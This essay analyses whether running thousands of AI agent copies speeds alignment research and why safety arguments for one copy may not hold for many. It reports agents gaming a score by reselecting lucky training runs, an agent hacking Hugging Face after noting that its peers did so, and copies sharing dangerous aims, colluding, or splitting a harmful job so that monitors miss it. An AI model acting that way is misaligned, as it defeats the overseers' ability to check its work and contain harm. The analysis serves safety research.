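In all these earlier experiments, agents worked towards a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the central questions of two papers and asked it to write its own paper on each. Human researchers had submitted the two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

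One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike what it was designed for. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. It could also delegate work to subagents, so each run was a small research deployment.

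The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews. The agents had also run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But each agent tested its hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too quickly. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours.

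The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers read their drafts, and one that judged only the finished paper never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a different approach. The agent working on data tables tried several signals without success, then concluded that no useful signal existed, which one of the human reviewers called a huge leap.

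Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have led the agents to a better approach. If they are right, more copies that make the same mistakes would mostly produce more papers of the same quality.

One copy in a thousand might make a better choice, and Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for weak research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Volume may have done so in the weak-to-strong experiment, because the best idea could be identified by its score. With an open question, somebody has to recognise the good paper among the thousand. The AI reviewers were right to reject these two drafts, but since both were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

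More encouragingly, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because the agents had no numerical test to exploit, but two runs are too few to tell.

The experiment has other weaknesses besides its size. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) had argued before the experiment that alignment research is held up mainly by the need for strategic judgement and precise questions, and Africa then reviewed the personas paper. The original authors had also spent far more time and computing power on their own papers.

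Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its developer's software to check whether their own software had caused the problems. This agent had nearly all the same problems, except that it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The team plans to test newer models on more papers. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open questions, but the rejections were clear enough that nobody should rely on these models to do such research unsupervised.

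*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research and development tasks and similarly found that agents work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". Anthropic evaluated Opus 5, a newer model than the ones Kirgis and colleagues used, and judged it "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

### Choosing what to measure

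Wen and colleagues conclude from their results that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing good evaluations. Li and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Meta, tested whether agents can take over designing evaluations too.

In one study, an agent had to create a benchmark of ten research tasks, watch other models attempt them, and revise the tasks over ten rounds. A good benchmark has to be hard enough to show what models can't yet do, but an agent can make tasks hard by making them impossible or grading the answers incorrectly. So AI judges also checked that the tasks were feasible, correct and useful.

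When the agent chose its own subject, it produced a benchmark that was too easy, and the model it was trying to challenge scored 90 out of 100. The researchers then asked for tasks about whether scientists' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' criticisms. The model still scored 84.4 when a person described the aim in one sentence, but 43.5 when a person supplied a detailed specification and selected the source material. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the benchmarks, scored 98, 83.1 and 65.9 on the three versions.

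Human advice also helped after the work had begun. On a benchmark about hidden faults in training code, the agent seemed to have stalled after five rounds. The researchers then continued the work in two separate versions. The score fell to 64.2 when a person gave three instructions about how to build the tasks, but only to 88.1 when the agent carried on alone.

These are single runs with ten tasks each, on benchmarks for AI research agents in general rather than for alignment. The detailed specification always came with selected sources, so it isn't clear which helped more. The agent that worked without human direction also had a different subject, which may have been easier. Still, the improvement from detailed direction was large and also appeared on models that weren't involved in the process.

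People seem to add most at the start, when someone has to turn a vague concern into a good test. This would explain why human directions didn't help in Chen and colleagues' experiment. People had already chosen the failures and the tests before the agents began, so the human ideas concerned only how to raise the scores, which agents can find out by trial and error. Li and colleagues, by contrast, asked the agent to decide what was worth scoring, and trial and error is much less useful for that.

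### What this implies about the number of copies

For outcome-gradable problems, a small number of copies can be enough. Each of the ten failures took a team of five agents at most 48 hours. At that rate, a hundred copies in twenty teams could work through a hundred similar failures in ten days. People would probably need much longer to build and validate a hundred good sets of tests, and more copies would not remove that delay unless agents got better at designing the tests.

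These experiments don't give a useful estimate of how many agents open-ended alignment research would need. None of them shows a group of agents, of any size, reliably choosing an important question, testing it properly and starting again when an approach fails. The agents also weren't asked for an overall safety assessment, which would estimate from all the evidence how likely the next AI system is to be safe. They therefore fall well short of Carlsmith's alignment MVP.

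Success on gradable problems might make it easier to automate research that is harder to judge. Carlsmith argues that automated researchers could help by doing a huge amount of experimental work on ways of evaluating AI output. Weak-to-strong supervision is a natural place to start. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. The drop from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on code suggests that they don't have such a method yet.

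Even gradable problems may need more copies as they get harder. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each attempt to correct them could take days to evaluate. If an attempt took two days instead of about an hour, five agents would need 60 days to make 150 attempts. A hundred and fifty agents could finish in two days, but none could learn from the others' results.

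## How much research each additional copy adds

A hundred copies rarely do a hundred times as much research as one. Some steps have to wait for the results of others, copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and all the copies need chips for their experiments. If these limits start to matter with only a few copies, a developer loses little by running a small deployment instead of a very large one. But a developer with a short lead might then fail to finish the research in time, however many copies it ran.

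### Steps that have to happen in order

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 hours, and 90 of those hours go to tasks that separate copies could do at the same time. Ten copies finish those tasks in 9 hours and the remaining steps take another 10, so the project takes 19 hours. A thousand copies finish the separate tasks in about five minutes, but the project still takes just over 10 hours.

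The version of Amdahl's law used earlier applies when machines do their share of the work instantly. If *N* copies share a fraction *p* of the work and the rest has to happen in order, the law becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

| Copies | Speed-up if 90% of the work divides | If 99% divides | If 99.9% divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
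| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99 | 909 |

Going from 100 copies to 10,000 makes the work ten times faster if 99.9% of it divides, but only 9% faster if 90% does.

Wen and colleagues, whose nine agents beat two researchers at weak-to-strong supervision, write that thousands of automated researchers could in principle compress months of human research into hours. They did not try this. Each of their teams had nine agents, although Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites their work as a case of thousands running in parallel. Training runs in the Wen study took up to two hours. If finding a good method takes ten runs in a row, with each result determining what to try next, those runs take up to 20 hours however many copies work on the problem.

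The figure of ten is an assumption and may be too low. Each of the nine agents worked for about 89 hours, long enough for a chain of 44 two-hour runs, which would take nearly four days. Some of the agents' methods also include steps that must run in sequence. One trains a student, uses the student's predictions to correct the teacher's labels, and then trains again.

So the claim is plausible for this problem, provided that "hours" can mean most of a day. Its plausibility depends heavily on the size of the models. Chen and colleagues used half-hour runs to correct known failures, and ten of those in a row take five hours. If a run on a large model takes a week, ten in a row take ten weeks.

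Finishing sooner also costs more. The nine agents used 800 agent-hours. Divided among a thousand copies, that would be 48 minutes each, too little for one full-length run. Running a thousand copies for 20 hours takes 20,000 agent-hours, or about $440,000 at the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid. The developer would spend about 24 times as much to finish in a sixth of the time.

### Research that takes decades

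Some alignment research may depend on much longer chains of sequential work. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives a simple model in which aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which adding people can't shorten. If such AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal in this model because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if doing so also completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

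In this model, forty people are enough to finish the work in 25 years. Four of them spend the whole time on the long pieces, and the other 36 complete all the short ones. Soares also considers a more realistic case in which only a twentieth of the effort on the short pieces succeeds, so those pieces would need 720 people instead of 36. In both cases, adding more people would not shorten the 25 years, even if the total reached ten thousand.

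Soares expects research that stays close to observing how present systems behave to divide well among many workers. For example, many people with good tools might learn how an unfamiliar artificial mind thinks. He expects theory to divide badly, because the field may not yet have the right concepts. In the worst case, the field would need a new generation of researchers who have learned the half-right concepts and are still young enough to replace them.

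One reader objected in the comments that his examples all come from mathematics and theory. Engineering work is much easier to divide, the reader wrote, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime suggests. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that enormous numbers of engineers would become useful once somebody did. In recent experiments, small teams of agents reduced ten known failures without any new theory. This weakens the reply for present models, but doesn't weaken it much for a far more capable successor, whose failures nobody can yet measure.

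A stronger reply is that fast copies supply the missing serial time. A copy that works 15 times as fast as a person, the speed in the 2023 calculation, does 25 years of thinking in 20 months. In Soares's model, 40 such copies would finish the job in that time. If he is right about the research, a developer should prefer a few fast copies to many slow ones.

Fast copies still have to wait for training runs, so their speed is a large advantage only where thinking takes up most of the time. Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a new generation of researchers, because they all start with the same concepts. A developer that wanted different starting concepts might have to train a different model.

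### Copies that have the same ideas

Wen and colleagues tested how much it helps to give copies different research directions. They ran two teams of nine agents on the same problem. They gave each agent on one team its own vague direction and gave the other team none. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They measured variety as the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment. For nine agents, this is 0 bits if they all work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. Agents given directions stayed spread across the families, while those without directions soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

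One team of each kind is too few to show how large the effect is, but the researchers saw something similar during development. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and agents that worked from it did much worse. Having Claude generate more ideas, check them and debate them reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Agents that choose the same family of methods may still try different versions of it. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals used the same published technique, but Anthropic reports that the agents improved on the usual version by adjusting the model's internal representations while it wrote its training examples. Small variations like this can be useful, but they won't help if no method in the family can solve the problem.

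Crowding becomes harder to prevent as the number of copies rises. People can easily write nine vague research directions, but a thousand distinct ones are much harder to write, and a list written by Claude will probably lean towards the methods it favours. If a developer has 20 good directions and a thousand copies, it has to put 50 copies on each.

A formula from statistics shows how quickly similarity can erode the value of numbers. Suppose *N* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging them is as good as averaging a smaller number of unrelated estimates:

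effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1, nine copies count as five and a thousand count as about ten. However many copies there are, they never count as more than 1/*ρ*. The formula is Amdahl's law with *ρ* in place of 1 − *p*, so the three columns of the table above also give the effective numbers of copies for correlations of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

This is only an analogy for research. The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and most research doesn't involve averaging estimates. The analogy is closest when many copies judge the same piece of work, such as an argument that a model is safe. If they tend to overlook the same flaws, a developer learns little more from a thousand reviews than from a hundred.

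Copies can avoid some duplication by reading one another's results. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing results, and copying every finding into each agent's own environment worked best. Agents could then browse and find results they would not have known to search for. But with this method, each copy in a team of a thousand would have more than a hundred times as much to read as in a team of nine.

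### The case for many copies

Similarity between copies matters much less when the aim is to find one good idea. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 unrelated ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. A correlation of 0.1 between the ideas lowers each figure by only about 5%.

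Even so, each tenfold increase in copies adds less than the one before. Something similar may already happen when agents optimise algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that such work may quickly hit diminishing returns, and that many people have observed this informally.

Returns diminish more slowly when few ideas would work but one success is enough. Suppose one idea in a thousand solves the problem and each copy tries one unrelated idea. Ten copies then have about a 1% chance of success, a hundred have about a 10% chance, and a thousand have about a 63% chance. Up to a few hundred copies, doubling the number almost doubles the chance. A developer that stopped at ten copies would give up most of the chance it could have had with a thousand.

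Some searches have low success rates. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a personal website, describes roughly 700 overnight attempts to train a small language model faster. Only 20 of the changes were kept, but together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11%, and they also worked on a model twice as deep. Because a computer could measure training time, nobody had to spend time on the roughly 680 failures.

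Seven hundred copies making one attempt each could have finished such a search much sooner. But each copy would have tested its change on the original program. Changes that help individually may not help in combination, so somebody would still have to combine the best ones and test them again.

Trying many ideas may also make up for weak research taste, at least where a score can identify the best one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers think it is debatable whether such work needs taste or just a large enough variety of ideas.

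Other useful work is easy to divide among copies because the tasks barely depend on one another. Before committing to a method, researchers often want to know which implementation details matter, how well the method would perform with a given amount of computing power, and what usually makes it fail. Answering these questions takes many separate experiments, which people often skip because each one takes effort. Agents also record their failures by default, so later copies can avoid repeating them. The 99.9% column in the table may be realistic for work like this.

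### Chips and tests that all the copies share

Even independent experiments need chips. Lermen estimates how much text ten thousand research agents would produce, but notes that the estimate assumes they have enough computing power to run their experiments. That is a large assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of models only 10%.

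Copies and experiments run on the same chips, so adding copies leaves fewer chips for experiments. If a developer has 10,000 chips, and each copy uses one and each experiment uses four, it can run 2,000 copies with one experiment each. Adding 1,000 copies takes 1,000 chips away from experiments, which leaves enough for only 1,750 experiments at a time. The research then slows down unless the extra copies make each experiment at least 14% more informative.

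How much research each additional copy adds depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this for AI research and describe it as inconclusive. If thought can easily replace experiments, extra copies remain valuable even when chips for experiments are scarce. If every idea needs a large experiment, extra copies mostly lengthen the queue for chips. Current alignment experiments are often small enough to keep that queue short.

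A company's spending is indirect evidence of how much research each additional copy adds. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a company that minimizes the cost of its research spends more on the inputs that add more. A 1% increase in one input then raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. If running copies takes 10% of the budget, 1% more copies add about 0.1% more effort. If the same relationship holds for larger increases, doubling the copies adds about 7%, or 23% if they take 30% of the budget.

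No public figures show what share of their budgets companies spend on running copies for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it evidently thought more copies were worth the computing power. But how a company divides its budget reflects its beliefs about what works, which could be wrong.

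Copies also share the tests that score their work. Lermen argues that alignment research mostly lacks good tests because properties such as honesty, not seeking power and accepting correction are hard to define and score. So far, agents have needed detailed direction from people to design such tests.

The more methods a search tries, the more luck inflates the best score. If a thousand methods are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. Wen and colleagues' agents exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one that scored highest, and used it to train the next generation.

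The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. If a test stays reliable for only ten submissions, a thousand copies can't submit even one idea each. A developer could check the winning submissions on held-back test data, as these researchers did, but someone has to produce that data and make sure it is sound.

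### Estimating the overall returns

Economists often summarise limits like these with the parallel returns exponent, *λ*. They assume that the rate of research is proportional to *N* to the power *λ*, where *N* is the number of copies. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the rate of research, but if *λ* is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many copies.

The table shows how much the number of copies needed depends on how much research each additional copy adds. The last column gives the number of copies that could do in one year what 600 researchers would do in ten, if each copy were as good and as fast as a researcher.

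| *λ* | Research rate with ten times as many copies | Research rate with a tenth as many copies | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10% | 6,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 20% | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 60,000 |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 50% | 1.3 million |

A low *λ* therefore supports arguments on both sides of the debate. If *λ* is 0.3, a developer that shuts down nine-tenths of its copies keeps half its research rate, so caution slows the work relatively little. But if the same developer has to meet a deadline only by adding copies, it may need more than it could ever run. Running the copies faster avoids this problem. At ten times human speed, 600 copies would do the work in a year at any value of *λ*, as long as the experiments also ran ten times faster.

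Estimates of *λ* are hard to obtain, even for ordinary AI research. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, which in its usual form is

rate of improvement = *N*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *N* is the amount of research labour and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. *β* measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

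Their calibration gives only the ratio *λ*/*β*. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year while research inputs also tripled, which makes the ratio about 1, so *λ* and *β* could both be 1 or both be 0.3. The ratio is also uncertain, since another estimate they cite has efficiency rising tenfold each year, which would make it about 2 with the same growth in inputs. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose".

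For a developer with a deadline, the ratio is the wrong number. Solving the equation with *N* held constant gives the time it takes to raise efficiency from *A*₀ to *A*₁:

time = (*A*₁^*β* − *A*₀^*β*) / (*β* × *N*^*λ*)

Using ten times as many copies divides this time by 10 to the power *λ*, whatever *β* is. So even if the ratio is 1, the extra copies could make the work ten times faster or only twice as fast. The ratio matters more over the long run, because it determines how much further a permanently larger team gets. Alignment research could also have a different exponent from research on efficiency, which has an unusually clear measure of success.

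Even if each extra copy adds little research, AI as a whole could still progress very fast. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that automation can offset diminishing returns to ideas in two ways. Advances in one area of research help other areas, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes explosive. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if further tasks are automated fast enough.

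Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, which they expect to be rising. It is based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstates the gain.

These feedback loops help alignment research less if developers try to keep it safe by limiting the AI researchers to human-level ability. Capabilities research can make up for a low *λ* by using better models, but alignment research under that restriction needs more copies, faster copies or more time.

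Forgoing better models could mean running many more copies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch index has the same effect on output as running 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, a model that scores ten points higher could do the same work with 5% to 22% as many copies. Whether this would make research safer depends on how much more dangerous each copy would be. The estimate also relies on outdated data from two studies of different tasks and models.

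Extrapolating from a small team with a single exponent can overstate how much each additional copy adds to a large one. If 90% of the work can be divided among copies, Amdahl's law implies that adding 1% more copies to a team of nine speeds the work up by 0.5%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 at that size. At a thousand copies, the same 1% speeds it up by less than 0.01%. The teams of five, nine and twelve agents didn't work on the same problem, and even if they had, their results would be little guide to how a thousand would perform.

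Developers could directly measure how much research additional copies add. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and note that AI labour would make the experiment cheaper. For alignment, a developer could set teams of 5, 50 and 500 agents to work on the same failure, first with a fixed number of chips for experiments and then with a number that grows with the team. Each agent cost Chen and colleagues $4 an hour. At that rate, running all three teams for 48 hours would cost about $107,000 for each chip arrangement, plus the chips for training.

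## Why a safety argument about one copy may not cover thousands

Each additional copy usually adds less research than the one before, but the risk it adds doesn't necessarily shrink in the same way. How risk grows depends on why the developer believed one copy was safe. If the developer thought the model was too weak to do serious harm, that belief gets harder to defend as the number of copies grows. Adding copies matters much less if the developer had good reason to trust the model's aims.

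Developers have begun to set out such reasons in safety cases, a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The number of copies is part of that context, so a developer could write a safety case for ten thousand of them. The third premise of the objection from scale concerns safety cases whose evidence comes from one copy or one run at a time.

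### Three ways to argue that a copy is safe

A developer can argue that a model couldn't do serious harm if it tried, that it very rarely tries, or that its aims are trustworthy. The first claim is the easiest to test, because people can tell a model to attempt something dangerous in a simulation and see whether it succeeds. But developers can no longer rely on that claim once models are capable enough. Anthropic has described a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deliberately do badly on their tests.

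Some safety cases combine these arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is about an agent that learns to be honest by debating. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. The first three claims are about the agent itself, but the fourth also depends on the number of errors. If each copy gives 100 answers a day and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a single copy makes one such error every 100 days on average, while 10,000 copies make 100 a day.

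*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. "System" could mean one copy or every copy the developer runs. This matters because even if any one copy is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten thousand copies does can be high.

### Many attempts at something one copy would probably fail

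Suppose a single attempt at some harmful act succeeds with probability *p*, and copies make *k* independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

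To keep the total risk from 10,000 attempts at 1%, the developer needs a model that succeeds only about once in a million attempts, which is very hard to show by testing. If a model fails *n* times in a row, testers can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, that chance could still be 1%, and a thousand attempts would then almost certainly include a success. Testers would need to see about three million failures in a row to bring the limit down to one in a million.

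These figures apply only if something makes thousands of copies attempt the same kind of harm. The cause could be a shared bad aim, an intruder's instructions, or a task they can't complete honestly.

Attempts by copies of one model are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the model knows how to break into one computer system in a thousand and always fails on the rest. If 1,000 copies attack the same system, their chance of success is still 0.1%, because they all know the same tricks. If each attacks a different system, the chance that at least one gets in is 63%. So the similarity between copies reduces the risk to a single system much more than the risk that some system on the internet is breached.

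A thousand copies running at once can be much more dangerous than one copy that makes a thousand attempts, because the developer has no chance to respond to early failures. Suppose one harmful attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the developer notices 10% of failed attempts and shuts down every copy when it does. If the copies try one after another, the chance that any succeeds is only about 1%. If 1,000 copies try at the same moment, the shutdown comes too late and the chance is 63%.

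### Jobs that no single copy could finish

The formula assumes each copy works alone. Suppose breaking into a network takes 1,000 hours, and the network's owner will fix the weakness in a week. One copy working at human speed has only 168 hours, so its chance of success is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of copies. Even unlimited testing of single copies would not reveal that six copies can finish in time if the work divides perfectly, or that 14 can if a tenth of it has to be done in order.

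Dividing a harmful job among copies can make it harder to recognise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a demonstration that individually safe answers can reveal harmful information when someone combines them. A monitor that reads one copy's work at a time might find nothing wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, argued in 2022 that many copies of a human-level AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* makes an argument about billions of fast emulated people and applies it to AIs too. Each AI in its example is about as clever as the author's friends, none of whom could take over the world, or even get past a major company's security, alone. Developers could therefore safely study any one of these AIs. In this example, the danger comes from going from one copy at human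 speed to billions of fast ones, even though the model is no more intelligent.

The argument shows that enough fast copies of a harmless AI can form a very powerful group, but it doesn't show that a research deployment would be large enough. A billion copies at 100 times human speed do a million times as much work per hour as 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. The smaller group still does the work of 100,000 people. It might do a great deal of harm with good internet access, but much less if it can only submit small experiments to a queue.

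The copies would also have to coordinate. If a developer can keep 10,000 copies from communicating, the main danger left from their number is repeated attempts, which the formula covers. If the copies have to communicate, the developer can test them as a team by giving 100 of them a simulated network to attack. Such a test is much better evidence about a group than any number of tests on single copies, although 10,000 copies might succeed where 100 fail.

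### Rare incidents in a large deployment

A model that could do harm may still be safe enough if it almost never tries. Suppose it causes an average of one incident per 10,000 agent-weeks, where an agent-week is one copy running for a week. The expected number of incidents is this rate multiplied by the total agent-time. If nine copies run for a week, the chance of an incident is 0.09%. Ten thousand copies would cause an average of one incident a week, but some weeks would have several and others none, so the chance of at least one in a given week is 63%. With 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic was running on its main internal platform in August 2026, that chance is 95%.

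Over a year, 10,000 copies would cause 52 incidents. If one incident in a thousand does serious harm, the chance of serious harm that year is about 5%. But if the developer can limit the damage from every incident to a spoiled experiment, 52 a year is only a nuisance. Large companies already operate this way. An employer of 10,000 people expects a few to steal, and it survives because one thief can rarely ruin it. The comparison with employers supports large deployments as long as the worst single incident is survivable.

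A small team of copies can't run long enough to show that a model's incident rate is very low. To be 95% confident that a model causes fewer than one incident per 10,000 agent-weeks, a developer needs about 30,000 agent-weeks without an incident. Nine copies would take 64 years to reach that total, and ten thousand copies would take three weeks. So the most direct evidence that a large deployment is safe comes from running a large deployment, which is very close to the circularity that critics complain about.

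Adding copies gradually helps less than one might hope. If 1,000 copies run for ten weeks without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below three per 10,000 agent-weeks. At that rate, 10,000 copies running for the next ten weeks would cause about 30 incidents. Simulated tests can supply evidence faster by deliberately putting copies in tempting situations, but they only cover situations that testers have thought of.

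The failure rate may not stay constant either. Großmann gives two reasons, besides repeated exposure, why rare failures matter at scale. One failure can affect many other systems, for example if an AI copies itself. Competition can also gradually favour behaviour that performs well at the expense of alignment.

A simple model shows how the first of these depends on number. Suppose each incident directly sets off *r* others on average, because copies read one another's messages and imitate what they see. As long as *r* is below 1, each original incident leads to

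total incidents = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If every other copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating an incident, the average number of imitations per incident, *r*, is 0.008 in a team of nine, which hardly matters. In a group of about 500, *r* is 0.5, which doubles the expected number of incidents. In a group of 10,000, *r* is about 10, so one incident could spread through much of the deployment, and watching nine copies would give almost no warning of this.

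The chance of imitation is a made-up number, but copies may well influence one another in this way. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent noted that its "peers" were "doing it" before it continued with the attack.

In this model, *r* depends on how many copies can see one another. Splitting 10,000 copies into isolated teams of nine brings *r* back down to 0.008, but the deployment as a whole still has as many original incidents as before. The split would also stop useful results from spreading between teams.

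### When every copy has the same fault

If a model is trustworthy in every situation its copies will meet, running many copies adds little risk. But a developer can't be certain the model is that trustworthy, and copies that share the same weights may all be untrustworthy at once.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 1% chance of having dangerous aims. The table compares two extremes. In one, the copies' aims are independent, as if each copy were a separately trained model. In the other, the aims are in the shared weights, so either every copy has dangerous aims or none does.

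| | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous copies | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous copy | almost 100% | 1% |
| Chance that most copies are dangerous | almost 0% | 1% |

The average number of bad copies is 100 in both cases, because each copy has a 1% chance of being bad whether or not faults are correlated. If faults are unrelated, the developer always has about 100 bad copies out of 10,000, whereas if all the copies share any fault, it usually has none but has a 1% chance of having 10,000.

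Whether a shared fault is worse than independent faults depends on how many dangerous copies it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, the shared fault is far safer, with a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of near certainty. If it takes thousands, or if good copies could stop the bad ones, the shared fault is far more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the incident rates above. If incidents come in bursts of 100 because every copy meets the same impossible task, 10,000 copies still average one incident a week, but the chance of having any in a given week falls from 63% to 1%.

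Shared faults also weaken the popular safeguard of having copies watch one another. *The IABIED statement* relies on this safeguard when it argues that billions of copies might be safe. If several copies look at an action from different angles, some should notice when it breaks the rules. Suppose one copy misses 10% of bad actions. If the copies' errors were independent, only 0.1% of bad actions would get past all three of a group of three. But if half of what each copy misses comes from a shared blind spot, about 5% would get past all three, and adding more copies would not bring that below 5%.

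The essay recognises that a single input, called a universal jailbreak, could make every copy of a model misbehave at once. It suggests giving copies slightly different filters and software that rewords their inputs, so that no single text works on all of them. That seems useful against hostile text but does little about aims that all the copies already have.

A developer could use two different models instead. If each has an independent 1% chance of dangerous aims, the chance that both do is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Using two models therefore helps if one can check the other, but increases the risk if a single dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe. Models trained on similar data with similar methods may also have similar faults, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

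A shared fault can outlast the copies that had it, because developers use models to generate training data for other models and to score those models' answers. OpenAI recommends that developers be able to trace every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Otherwise, developers could shut down all ten thousand copies and the next model could still have the fault.

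### Whether good behaviour carries over to a group

A correct judgement about a model on its own may not apply to the model in a group, because the tests may not have covered groups. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a collection of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a whole. He cites Hammond and colleagues (2025) on the risks of miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents.

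The studies he collects give this some support. In one, each agent had its own default opinion, but pressure to conform could drive the population to the opposite one. In another, changing the order agents interacted in substantially altered the group's decisions, even though the models and instructions stayed the same. A third compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria.

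These results show that a developer can't assume a group will behave as well as its members do, but not that groups of trustworthy agents usually misbehave. Großmann acknowledges that the studies define alignment in different ways, and that none first showed its agents to be fully aligned on their own. An organisation that scores worse on ethics may just be exposing flaws its members already had.

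*The IABIED statement* is more optimistic and proposes rules to keep a group stable. Every copy would stop after twenty years of experienced time, most would be less than a year old, and newer copies would watch the older ones. This should limit gradual drift, because new copies start from the weights that people tested. A commenter replied that a civilisation of human-level systems differs from one such system in many ways. For instance, the civilisation might build a much more powerful and badly misaligned AI, as people seem likely to do. That worry applies directly to copies that do AI research.

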